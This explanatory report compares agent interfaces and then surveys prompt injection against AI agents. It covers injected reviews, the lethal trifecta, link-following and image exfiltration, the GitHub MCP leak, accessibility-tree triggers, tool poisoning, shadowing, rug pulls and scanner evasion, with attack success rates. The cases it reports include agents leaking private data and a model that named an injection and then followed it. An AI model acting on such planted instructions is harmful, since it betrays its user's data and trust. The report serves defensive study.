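Testing the same tasks through both screens and tools is more informative about whether tools are still useful than screen scores alone, because a model that scores well on screens might do better still with tools. Scores on screen and browser tasks have risen quickly, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claims the best performance yet in both. Some researchers expect agents to operate ordinary screens so well that websites will have no reason to build anything else.

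*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compared screen and API access using recent Gemini Flash models. The agents did about as well through a screen as through an API, with a gap of at most four points, and the screen was ahead in two of four competitions. The tasks involved moving through simulated buildings and marking objects in 3D scans and videos. Aggarwal and Welleck wrote the on-screen software themselves and gave it the same operations as the API. The result suggests that good models now lose little accuracy by clicking, but not that they can cope with every badly designed booking page.

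Tests on ordinary software often compare agents that use the screen with agents that type commands on the command line. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of 343 tasks through the screen, taking 622 seconds per task, and 67.2% through the command line, taking 141 seconds. *GUI vs. CLI* also found the best screen agent ahead of the command-line agent, at 59.1% against 48.2%, but when the researchers added skills that the command-line agent lacked, its score rose to 69.3%. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), every command-line agent outperformed every screen agent on 45 phone tasks chosen to suit commands, with about half as many steps. Which interface performs better depends heavily on the operations each one offers.

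MCP servers have the same problem. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, compared three agents on 729 tasks in business software. One used publicly available MCP servers for that software, another used a browser, and the third wrote commands that called the software's API directly. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per task in US dollars:

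| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Commands and API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, 0.51 | 72.2%, 3.29 | 72.7%, 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, 0.58 | 79.9%, 3.97 | 78.7%, 1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, 0.23 | 73.4%, 0.43 | 73.5%, 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, 0.11 | 68.9%, 0.69 | 77.5%, 0.09 |

The MCP agents did badly because their tools didn't cover the work. One agent asked to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing orders, so it opened a support ticket. On ServiceNow, a platform for managing IT requests, the server had 83 narrow tools, and agents completed at most 18.5% of the tasks. On ERPNext, a business management system, the server had only seven general tools, and every model completed more than half of the tasks.

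When Bechard and colleagues gave the agent a single general tool for making API requests, it closed nearly all of the gap. They therefore attribute the gap to the narrow tool sets rather than to MCP itself. Official MCP servers typically expose only a small part of the underlying API.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the MCP agent costs slightly less per attempt than the agent that writes commands, but more per completed task because it fails more often. Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives $1.55 per completed task for MCP, $0.77 for commands and $4.56 for the browser.

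The choice between MCP and commands may matter less than the software that runs the agent. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested seven such programs on one software task. Within the same program, the cost ratios between MCP and the command line ranged from 0.43 to 29.06, so the comparison was inconclusive. Agents also didn't always use the interface they were given. Only six of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively.

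The two sides of the dispute rely on different measurements, and both can be right. Success rates on matched tasks support the claim that capable models can often work without a special interface. In the shop experiment, GPT-5 scored higher on vague requests with HTML (0.78) than with MCP (0.65). But it took 641 seconds per task with HTML, compared with 119 with MCP, and on basket and checkout tasks it scored only 0.64 with HTML, compared with 0.98 with MCP. Costs and running times mostly favour direct access. Cheaper models won't necessarily remove that advantage, because lower token prices reduce the cost of both methods.

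Evidence on reliability is weaker. The test with injected faults shows that MCP agents are fragile, but it included no browser agent for comparison. Browser agents can also fail, for example when a page's layout changes. To find out which interface is more reliable, researchers would need to run the same tasks repeatedly through both, with comparable faults in each.

An agent could also use both interfaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks only by command and 51 only in the browser. Choosing the right interface for each task would have raised its success rate from about 73% to 89.1%. With both available, it used the browser for 82% of its calls and completed only 72.1% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 chose better and completed 83.0%, the highest result on that platform.

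## Prompt injection through tool results and web content

The agents in the benchmarks failed by accident, because a tool was missing or a step went wrong. An attacker can also make an agent fail just by writing something where the agent will read it, without access to the agent, its model or its servers.

### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent whether the Norvik H5 headphones tend to break. The AI application is connected to two MCP servers. Shop A's server has a tool that fetches customer reviews, and the email provider's server has tools that search the user's mail and send messages. Both companies are honest, and their tools work exactly as defined.

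An outsider has posted a five-star review of the headphones. Most of it is ordinary praise, but one paragraph addresses AI assistants. When the agent requests the reviews, the shop's server returns this one with the rest. A description stands here in place of the attacker's words:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Five stars. Comfortable for hours. [Paragraph for AI assistants: a pretext for needing the customer's latest invoice, and an address to send it to]"
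  }]
}
```

The host puts the result into the model's context, where the user's question is now followed by what looks like another step of the same task. If the model treats the paragraph as an instruction, it requests `search_mail` with the query "invoice". Once it has the invoice, it requests `send_mail` with the attacker's address. The email server checks the credential, which is valid, and sends the message. The model then answers the original question, perhaps quite well, by telling the user that the headphones are sturdy.

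Every message in this exchange conforms to the protocol, and the log would look the same if the user had wanted to forward an invoice. The model failed by treating a stranger's text as the user's instruction. The host may ask the user to approve the email, but this helps only if the user reads the request.

This attack requires only an account that can post reviews. An attacker can also put such instructions in a tool definition (tool poisoning), but that requires control over what a server offers.

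### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Simon Willison, the developer and blogger who coined the term "prompt injection", named it after SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A careless program builds each command by pasting the user's input into it:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

The database treats the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the name and tries to parse the remaining letters as part of the command, which causes an error. If an attacker types valid SQL after the apostrophe, the database may run it.

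Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE name = ?`, and supplies the name separately. The database determines the structure of the command without using the name, so nothing in the name can run as a command.

Language models have no such placeholder. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. Labels around the review don't change this, because they are tokens in the same sequence as the attack. They make the model less likely to obey the review, but they don't rule it out.

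A model can't ignore all instructions in the content it reads, because users often want it to follow some of them. Someone who asks a coding agent to install a program according to its manual wants it to follow the manual. The agent has to judge whether each step serves the user's purpose, and attackers write their instructions to look as if they do.

David C therefore argues against treating the problem as a form of code injection. He compares the model to a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a successful attack can do. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI also admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.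 Neither position is a proof. The architecture doesn't guarantee that a model will resist an attack, but it also doesn't determine how often a well-trained model will fail.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content the attacker could have written, and the ability to send information to the outside.

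All three can come from servers that nobody would object to. Suppose a user who runs a small software project connects these:

| Server | What its tools do | What it adds to the session |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Search the user's own notes | Private data |
| Web reader | Fetch public web pages | Untrusted content |
| Issue tracker | File public bug reports | A way to send data out |

An agent with only the notes and the tracker could publish a private note by mistake, but no attacker can prompt it to. If it has only the notes and the web reader, a hostile page can distort its answer, but the agent has no tool that publishes a note. This holds only if the web reader doesn't accept arbitrary addresses, because an address can carry data. An agent with only the web reader and the tracker can post rubbish under the user's name but has no notes to reveal. If the agent has all three, a hostile page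 can cause it to search the notes and copy the results into a public bug report.

Each server's developer could review it carefully and find nothing wrong, because the developer doesn't know what else the user has connected. The danger appears only when one model has all their tools in the same session. A single mail server with search and send tools can also supply the whole trifecta, because email is private, anyone can send the user a message, and the agent can send replies.

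Willison blames MCP in part, because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. The protocol's maintainers replied in a Model Context Protocol blog post on tool annotations, which discusses a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The code tool was the decisive part, and the maintainers point out that it would be just as dangerous if it were built into the host. In their view, MCP adds "the ease of assembling the chain."

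The two sides hardly disagree about the mechanism. Two months before the trifecta post, Willison (2025) himself wrote in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that these vulnerabilities are not inherent to MCP and arise whenever a model with tools reads untrusted input. His example was a WhatsApp server, where an incoming message could contain the attack. But how easily tools can be combined matters a good deal in practice. A developer who writes a custom connector has at least some occasion to think about what it will be combined with, while someone who adds a fourth server from a menu probably won't think about it.

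The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that reads hostile pages can do damage by deleting files or buying things, even if it has no access to private data and no way to send data out.

#### Ways out that don't look like sending

Users can recognise that `send_mail` could leak data, but other routes are much less obvious. Any tool that requests a URL can include stolen text in it, which the site's owner can then read in the server log. Loading an image or clicking a link can leak data in the same way.

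Willison (2026) describes a case of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could include images from outside websites, and opening an email sent requests to those sites. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, can create download links that need no login. An injected instruction could make the agent put such links in the image addresses, so the requests would carry them to the attacker, who could then download the files.

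In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor found a different way to get files out of Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The agent could contact only approved internet domains, but these included Anthropic's own API, which accepts file uploads. PromptArmor injected instructions containing an attacker's API key, and the agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account.

### The GitHub case of May 2025

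GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. A pull request proposes a change to a repository's files, and anyone can read it if the repository is public. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work with public and private repositories, issues and pull requests.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a prompt injection attack through a GitHub issue. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. They filed an issue on the Pacman repository with instructions for the agent hidden in a suggestion to add information about the project's author. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus in the Claude Desktop app to look at the open issues.

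The agent fetched the issues, read the planted one, and opened the private repositories to collect material about their owner. It then put the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary into a public pull request on the Pacman repository.

The server exists to perform each of these actions. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison recognised the complete trifecta in one server, which reads public issues, reads private repositories and publishes pull requests. Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub therefore couldn't fix the problem with a patch on its side. The attack did depend on permissions, because it needed a credential that covered both public and private repositories.

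Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even an attentive user might have approved each call, because reading a repository and opening a pull request are ordinary steps in fixing an issue.

The researchers attacked their own account, so the case shows that the attack was possible, but not how often real attackers tried it. Invariant Labs claims that the attack affects any agent using the server, whatever the model. Every such agent is exposed, but the chance of success depends on the model, and the one tested, Claude 4 Opus, is well over a year old. The company also sells software that detects such attacks, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, though it published the agent's full record of actions for others to check.

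### A leak through links in July 2026

In July 2026, Ayush Paul published *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, a report on Anthropic's chat application, which remembers facts from earlier conversations and reads web pages with a tool called `web_fetch`. These two features are enough for a trifecta, because the memory can hold private data, a fetched page can contain hostile text, and a requested address can carry data out.

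Anthropic had anticipated the obvious attack, in which a page tells the model to put the user's secrets into a web address and visit it. Willison, who summarised the report, had admired the defence, which restricted the tool to addresses that the user had typed or that the companion search tool had returned. Ordinary software enforced this rule, so no prompt could override it. But the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched.

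Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to another page of letter links. He claimed on the site that AI assistants had to identify themselves by finding their user's profile, letter by letter. The tool allowed each link, but by following them the model spelled out what it knew, one fetch per letter, and the site's log recorded its choices. Paul recovered the user's name, home city and employer.

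The site showed the hostile pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetching software. A person who checked the same address in a browser would have seen something harmless.

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and paid no bounty. It removed the tool's ability to follow links found in fetched pages. This fixes the problem but makes the tool less useful, since much of the web's value comes from following links. A tool that appears only to read can send information, because whoever owns the pages can see which one it requests next.

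### Instructions that visitors never see

A shop's customers can read a malicious review and perhaps report it, but much of what an agent reads from a page is invisible to customers. *LoginTrap* (2026), a paper on attacks against web agents, lists the routes by which hostile content can reach a model: page text, HTML structure, accessibility data, visual elements such as pop-ups and banners, and the sequence of steps on a site. It treats the last as a separate route because an attacker can insert an extra step into an otherwise normal task.

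Hidden text is the simplest method. A web page can contain white text on a white background, or text one pixel high, which visitors can't see but text-extraction software still passes to the model. Willison recounts a November 2025 demonstration with Google's coding tool Antigravity, in which a web page that looked like a technical guide contained instructions in one-pixel type that led the agent to collect the user's passwords for cloud services and send them out.

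Accessibility labels can legitimately differ from the visible page. A button that shows only a basket icon needs a text label for screen readers, and an agent that works from the accessibility tree reads that label too. Alternative text for images works the same way. A site owner who looks at the page will not notice if a label contains three sentences addressed to an AI model.

Structured data can also carry injected instructions. A Schema.org record for a product can include free text, such as a description or the body of a review. If the shop's template copies customer reviews into its JSON-LD, an outsider can add text to the markup without breaking into the site. The model reads that text only if the application extracts the JSON-LD block, but NLWeb returns such records by design. Validation tools won't help much, since they check whether a field is present and has the right form, and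 a hostile review can pass both checks.

#### An experiment with the accessibility tree

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack via HTML Accessibility*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) tested this route with a web agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Their attacks were strings of tokens, called triggers, rather than ordinary sentences. A program searched for a trigger that made the model produce a chosen action, such as clicking a particular advertisement.

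The search starts with some string, replaces tokens in it, and keeps replacements that make the chosen action more probable. To get a trigger that works whatever the user has asked for, Johnson and colleagues ran it over 25 different user goals at once. It looked for the trigger with the lowest value of

−Σ log p(action | text before the trigger + trigger + text after it)

where the sum runs over the 25 prompts. A low value means that the model is likely to produce the action in all of them.

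They made one trigger for each of five real websites, including a chess site and a tour company, and tested each one on copies of the agent's prompt with 200 new goals. The triggers produced the attacker's action in at least 83% of cases on every site. They failed most often when the user's request had one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo.

In a harder test, Johnson and colleagues optimised a single trigger on eight login pages and tried it on eleven others, where the agent was supposed to log in for the user. The agent leaked both the username and the password on three of the eleven pages, and at least one of the two on six. The attack assumed that a malicious browser extension inserts the trigger into the page. An extension with that much access could often read the password directly, so the result is better evidence that a trigger can work across pages than that this attack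 is likely.

The 83% figure does not apply to the agents people now use. The search needs access to the model's internal values, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish, and the triggers had no effect when the researchers tried them on two other small models. The experiment does show that text in the accessibility tree can control an agent. It also makes filtering out suspicious sentences a less promising defence, because an optimised trigger need not look like a sentence.

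### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate means little unless the number of attempts and the defences in place are also reported. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests published in July 2026. The table gives results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it acts. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

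| Test, and attempts per scenario | Defences | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | None | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.45% (8 of 40) |
| Coding, 200 | Probes | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) |
| Screen control, 200 | None | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.82% (4 of 14) |
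| Screen control, 200 | Probes | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) |
| Browser, 10 | None | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Browser, 10 | Auto mode | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Probes inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

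Opus 5 resists injection far better than Opus 4.8 in every row, but resistance does not simply rise with a model's general ability. Mythos 5 did well in coding and screen control but failed in more than half of the browser scenarios without defences, so a model's rate in one kind of work is a poor guide to its rate in another.

The zeros in the last row are impressive, but they come from 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are independent, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, by the usual 95% bound. Attackers will also look for situations the test didn't include. In the coding test, the attacking program had trained on earlier models, so one that trained on Opus 5 itself might do better.

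Comparisons between companies are harder. Anthropic also used a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. It contains 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models:

| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
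| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Meta's Muse Spark had the best result outside Anthropic, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would favour the competitors, but Anthropic ran the comparison and had an interest in the outcome.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's reporting has been narrower than Anthropic's. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, the system card for GPT-5.5 gave a score only for known attacks on connectors. That score can't be compared with the rates above.

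Defenses against prompt injection have improved quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 with screen control succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%. Five months later, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of 14 scenarios.

#### From one document to two hundred

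A low rate per attempt can still add up. Assume that each hostile document has a 1% chance of taking over an agent, and that the agent reads 200 such documents whose effects are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. At 0.2% per document it is still 33%.

Real attempts are not independent, and the published rates grow more slowly than this formula predicts. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% would become 38% after 15 independent attempts, but the measured figure is 20.0%. The gap is wider in an older Gray Swan benchmark of Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred, while a hundred independent attempts would have reached 99%. This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. All of Opus 5's failures in screen control came from one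 of 14 scenarios, where about 15 of 200 attempts (7.5%) worked, and its average across all 14 was 0.54%.

An ordinary user won't meet 200 hostile documents in a row. If one document in a thousand is hostile and each hostile document has a 0.2% chance of success, an agent that reads 200 documents has about a 0.04% chance of at least one successful attack. An attacker who doesn't know the user's setup may also do worse than a tester who does. Anthropic similarly notes that its tests let the attacker practise on the exact scenario and try again without fear of detection.

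By contrast, an attacker who plants the same text where 10,000 agents will read it can expect about 20 successes at a rate of 0.2%, and doesn't need to compromise any particular agent. This is Willison's point when he calls 99% a failing grade in application security. The risk may be tolerable for one person's shopping agent, but a company that runs thousands of agents with access to customer records has to expect some attacks to succeed.

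The strongest claim so far is that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, resisted all 720 attempts that the firm Trajectory Labs made against three Claude models in auto mode, across 72 scenarios. Anthropic commissioned the test but did not see the scenarios beforehand. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and he describes an attack that he doubts auto mode can stop, in which a software package's manual tells developers to run a second program before running their tests, and that program steals data. The agent has a good reason to run the program, and neither the manual nor the command looks unusual.

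## Malicious and altered tool definitions

An attacker who runs an MCP server can reach the model more reliably than one who puts malicious instructions in a review. The server's tool definitions are normally in the model's context before work begins, whereas a review gets there only if the agent fetches it. WebMCP gives the owner of any page the user opens a similar opportunity, because the site writes the tool definitions.

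Suppose the user who asked about the headphones also connects a currency converter. Its tool definition might look like this, with a description in brackets in place of the attacker's words:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "description": "Convert an amount between two currencies. [Paragraph for the model: a rule for every email it sends, and an invented reason for the rule]",
  "inputSchema": {
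    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "from": { "type": "string" },
      "to": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "from", "to"]
  }
}
```

The model reads the whole definition, while the user may see only "Convert currency" in a list of tools. If the user then asks the agent to email a friend about the headphones, the model may apply the attacker's rule to that email. The converter's code never runs, so a log of its calls would be empty.

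### Four forms of attack

#### Poisoning

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) named tool poisoning and demonstrated it on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers connected a server with a tool for adding two numbers. They gave the tool an extra text parameter and, in its description, instructed the model to fill that parameter with the contents of a configuration file and a private login key from the user's computer. When the user asked for a sum, the model read the files and sent them to the server with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded dialog didn't show the key.

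Invariant Labs recommends showing users each tool's full definition. A careful reader could then spot poisoning or text that interferes with another server's tool. Showing the definition once doesn't protect against later changes, and it won't expose an imitation that copies the original's text. Few users will read everything, since a hundred definitions may run to 22,000 words.

#### Interference with another server's tool

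Invariant Labs' other experiment connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server with another tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the attacker instead. The agent didn't mention the change, which was visible only in the arguments of the tool call. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The email company can't prevent it, because the attack doesn't alter its server or tool definitions.

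#### Changes after approval

The currency converter's definition could be harmless for a month, until thousands of people had approved it, and then change to include the rule about email. This is often called a rug pull. Clients fetch a tool list again when it expires, so a changed definition can arrive during normal operation.

A client can detect such changes by computing a hash of each definition, a short value that changes whenever the text does. It stores the hash when the user approves the tool, compares it with the hash of every later version, and asks for approval again if they differ. This practice, called pinning, stops silent changes to a definition, including those that introduce poisoning or interference. It doesn't detect a definition that was malicious from the start, an imitation that the user approved by mistake, or a change to the server's code that leaves the definition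 the same. Legitimate servers also change their definitions, and users who have to approve every update may stop reading them.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined 12 frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build agents. None compared new tool definitions with old ones. All 12 fetched the tool list at most once per session, so a useful safeguard would have to store hashes of the definitions between sessions. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem, the maintainers of the MCP software development kit answered that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls".

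#### Imitation of a trusted name

An attacker can also give a malicious tool the same name as a legitimate one, such as `send_mail` from the user's email provider, so that the host or the model picks the wrong one. In 14 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 test scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks tested, refuses to load two tools with the same name. Attacks on it succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for most of the others. The rule blocks exact duplicates without inspecting any text, but an attacker can evade it with a slightly different name, and it doesn't protect a user who has installed only the fake.

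A digital signature can help in that case. The developer signs the definitions or the whole package with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. A client that knows the email provider's key can reject an impostor and detect changes by anyone other than the signer. Signing doesn't stop poisoning, interference or later changes by the signer, because attackers can sign their own malicious definitions.

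### MCPTox and real servers

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow poisoned tool definitions. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote attacks for each server, partly with the help of language models. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

In each test, Wang and colleagues placed a poisoned definition in the model's context beside the server's real ones, gave the model a harmless request and recorded the call it wrote. They counted the attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose. A call to the poisoned tool counted as a failure because it would be easier to notice.

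Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. Attacks most often failed because the model ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked.

Attacks that altered one argument of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the model call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool, and 26.7% when it matched a different one. An altered argument is probably harder for a model to notice because the rest of the call is what the user requested.

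An attack that works in a tool result may fail in a tool definition. Wang and colleagues copied attacks from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark of injection through tool results, into tool definitions. Against the small model Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the attacks written for MCPTox. A tool result is the newest text in the context, while a definition is one of many pieces of background, so the model needs some reason to connect the definition with the current request.

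MCPTox records the call a model writes, but not what happens afterwards, when the host might block the call or the user might refuse it. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) went further by running 32 poisoning cases through Cline, an agent that works inside a code editor. In tests of command execution, code injection and information leaks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded at least 98% of the time. The agent also completed the user's request at least 99% of the time, so the user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

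### Automated attacks and scanners

The MCPTox attacks follow fixed patterns. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to rewrite poisoned descriptions over several rounds, guided by two other models, one acting as the agent under attack and the other as a security scanner. The paper focused on implicit poisoning, in which the poisoned tool is never called, and used 548 MCPTox cases of that type for comparison.

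Li and colleagues achieved their highest success rate, 84.2%, against GPT-3.5-turbo, up from 48.2% with the original MCPTox attacks. That comparison is doubtful because Wang and colleagues had measured at most 6.8% for the same type of attack on the same model. The starting rates for other models are closer to Wang and colleagues' measurements. Success rose from 59.5% to 82.9% on o1-mini and from 44.8% to 78.4% on DeepSeek-V3. All of these are older models, and Li and colleagues ran each test only once.

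The rewriting also helped the attacks get past scanners, which are programs that check definitions for malicious content. With o1-mini as the judge, the scanner AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the original attacks and 1.0% of the rewritten ones. A better detector flagged 77.4% of the originals and 31.4% of the rewritten ones. Scanners are therefore least effective against attackers who can test and revise their attacks on a scanner beforehand.

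Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simpler scanner that doesn't use a language model. It looks for encoded text, unusually long descriptions and phrases typical of instructions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless definitions (7.2%). Most false warnings would concern definitions that mention another tool for good reason, for example to tell the model which of the two reads text files.

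Such a scanner catches crude poisoning and interference, but it must run again after each update to catch them in the new definition. It misses instructions phrased as company policy or written in another language. It also doesn't flag an imitation with a clean description, and it doesn't inspect what the server's code does.

### Capability and vulnerability

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Reasoning mode raised the success rate on Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. The effect of size was less consistent. In reasoning mode, the success rate was 41.8% for the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion.

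The proposed mechanism is plausible for models with little training against injection. To carry out a planted instruction, a model has to notice it, recognise when it applies and call the right tool with the right arguments. A weak model may be safe only because it fails at one of these steps.

Newer results don't support a general rule. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in their 12 frameworks. Each agent had access to an honest server, a malicious server and a folder with a planted secret. The researchers also played the attacker by running a web server that logged every request. They counted an attack as successful if the agent contacted or tried to contact that server, or read the planted file.

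Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. It fell from 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for its successor, Sonnet 5, but rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. These differences fit the view that training against such attacks matters more than general ability.

In this test, the secret reached the researchers' server in only 255 of the 2,113 attacks counted as successful. This is partly due to the experiment's design, since about half of the successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which returned a dummy answer without sending anything on.

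*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the five tests that relied on the wording of a tool's description, the average attack success rate was lower for the newer models in three and the same for both groups in two. But individual models sometimes did worse than their predecessors. In one test, attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the older Claude model and 50% of the time against the newer one. Attacks that relied only on the presence of a malicious tool still worked at least 94% of the time on average.

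Low attack success rates call for some caution. Shaikh and Montaruli based their attacks on published techniques, which may have been included in recent models' training. They also didn't check how often the agents completed the same tasks without an attack. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% in their test, possibly because the model used tools poorly in their setup. Running an automated attack like Li and colleagues' against the latest Claude models would be a more demanding test.

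Even a model that recognises an attack may carry it out. In four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model described the instruction as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

### Seven clients compared

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested four poisoned tools on each of seven applications that can connect to MCP servers (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026). The tools were meant to make the agent read private files, log the user's other tool calls, show a deceptive link or run a script from the internet. A "partial" result means the attack went ahead with warnings or limits.

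| Client | Model | Private files | Logging | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
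| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Huang and colleagues argue that the client matters more than the model. Their table doesn't establish this, because Cursor, the clearest outlier, ran on an unspecified mix of models. They also attribute several safe results to Claude Sonnet 4.5's own refusals. Cline refused to read private files in this test but let most attacks through in *When the Manual Lies*, which used older models. The attacks also differed, but the newer model probably explains much of the improvement.

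The client's interface still made some difference. Continue showed the deceptive link, but users could see the real address by hovering over it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI were safe from that attack because they run in a text terminal, where Huang and colleagues found that no clickable link appeared. Five of the seven clients didn't check definitions when they loaded them, and the other two checked them only partially. All of these versions date from 2025, so the table is a poor guide to which client is safest now.

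Frameworks gave even less protection. In nine of the 12 that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, attacks succeeded 23.4% to 26.1% of the time overall, and none of the 12 checked tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass definitions on unchanged. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted.

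Microsoft's argument is reasonable for a local server. Someone who installs a malicious one is already running the attacker's code on their own computer, and that code may be able to read the private files without the model. But a remote server's code runs on the attacker's machine and receives only what the client sends. A poisoned definition gives that attacker a way to reach the user's files and other servers through the agent.

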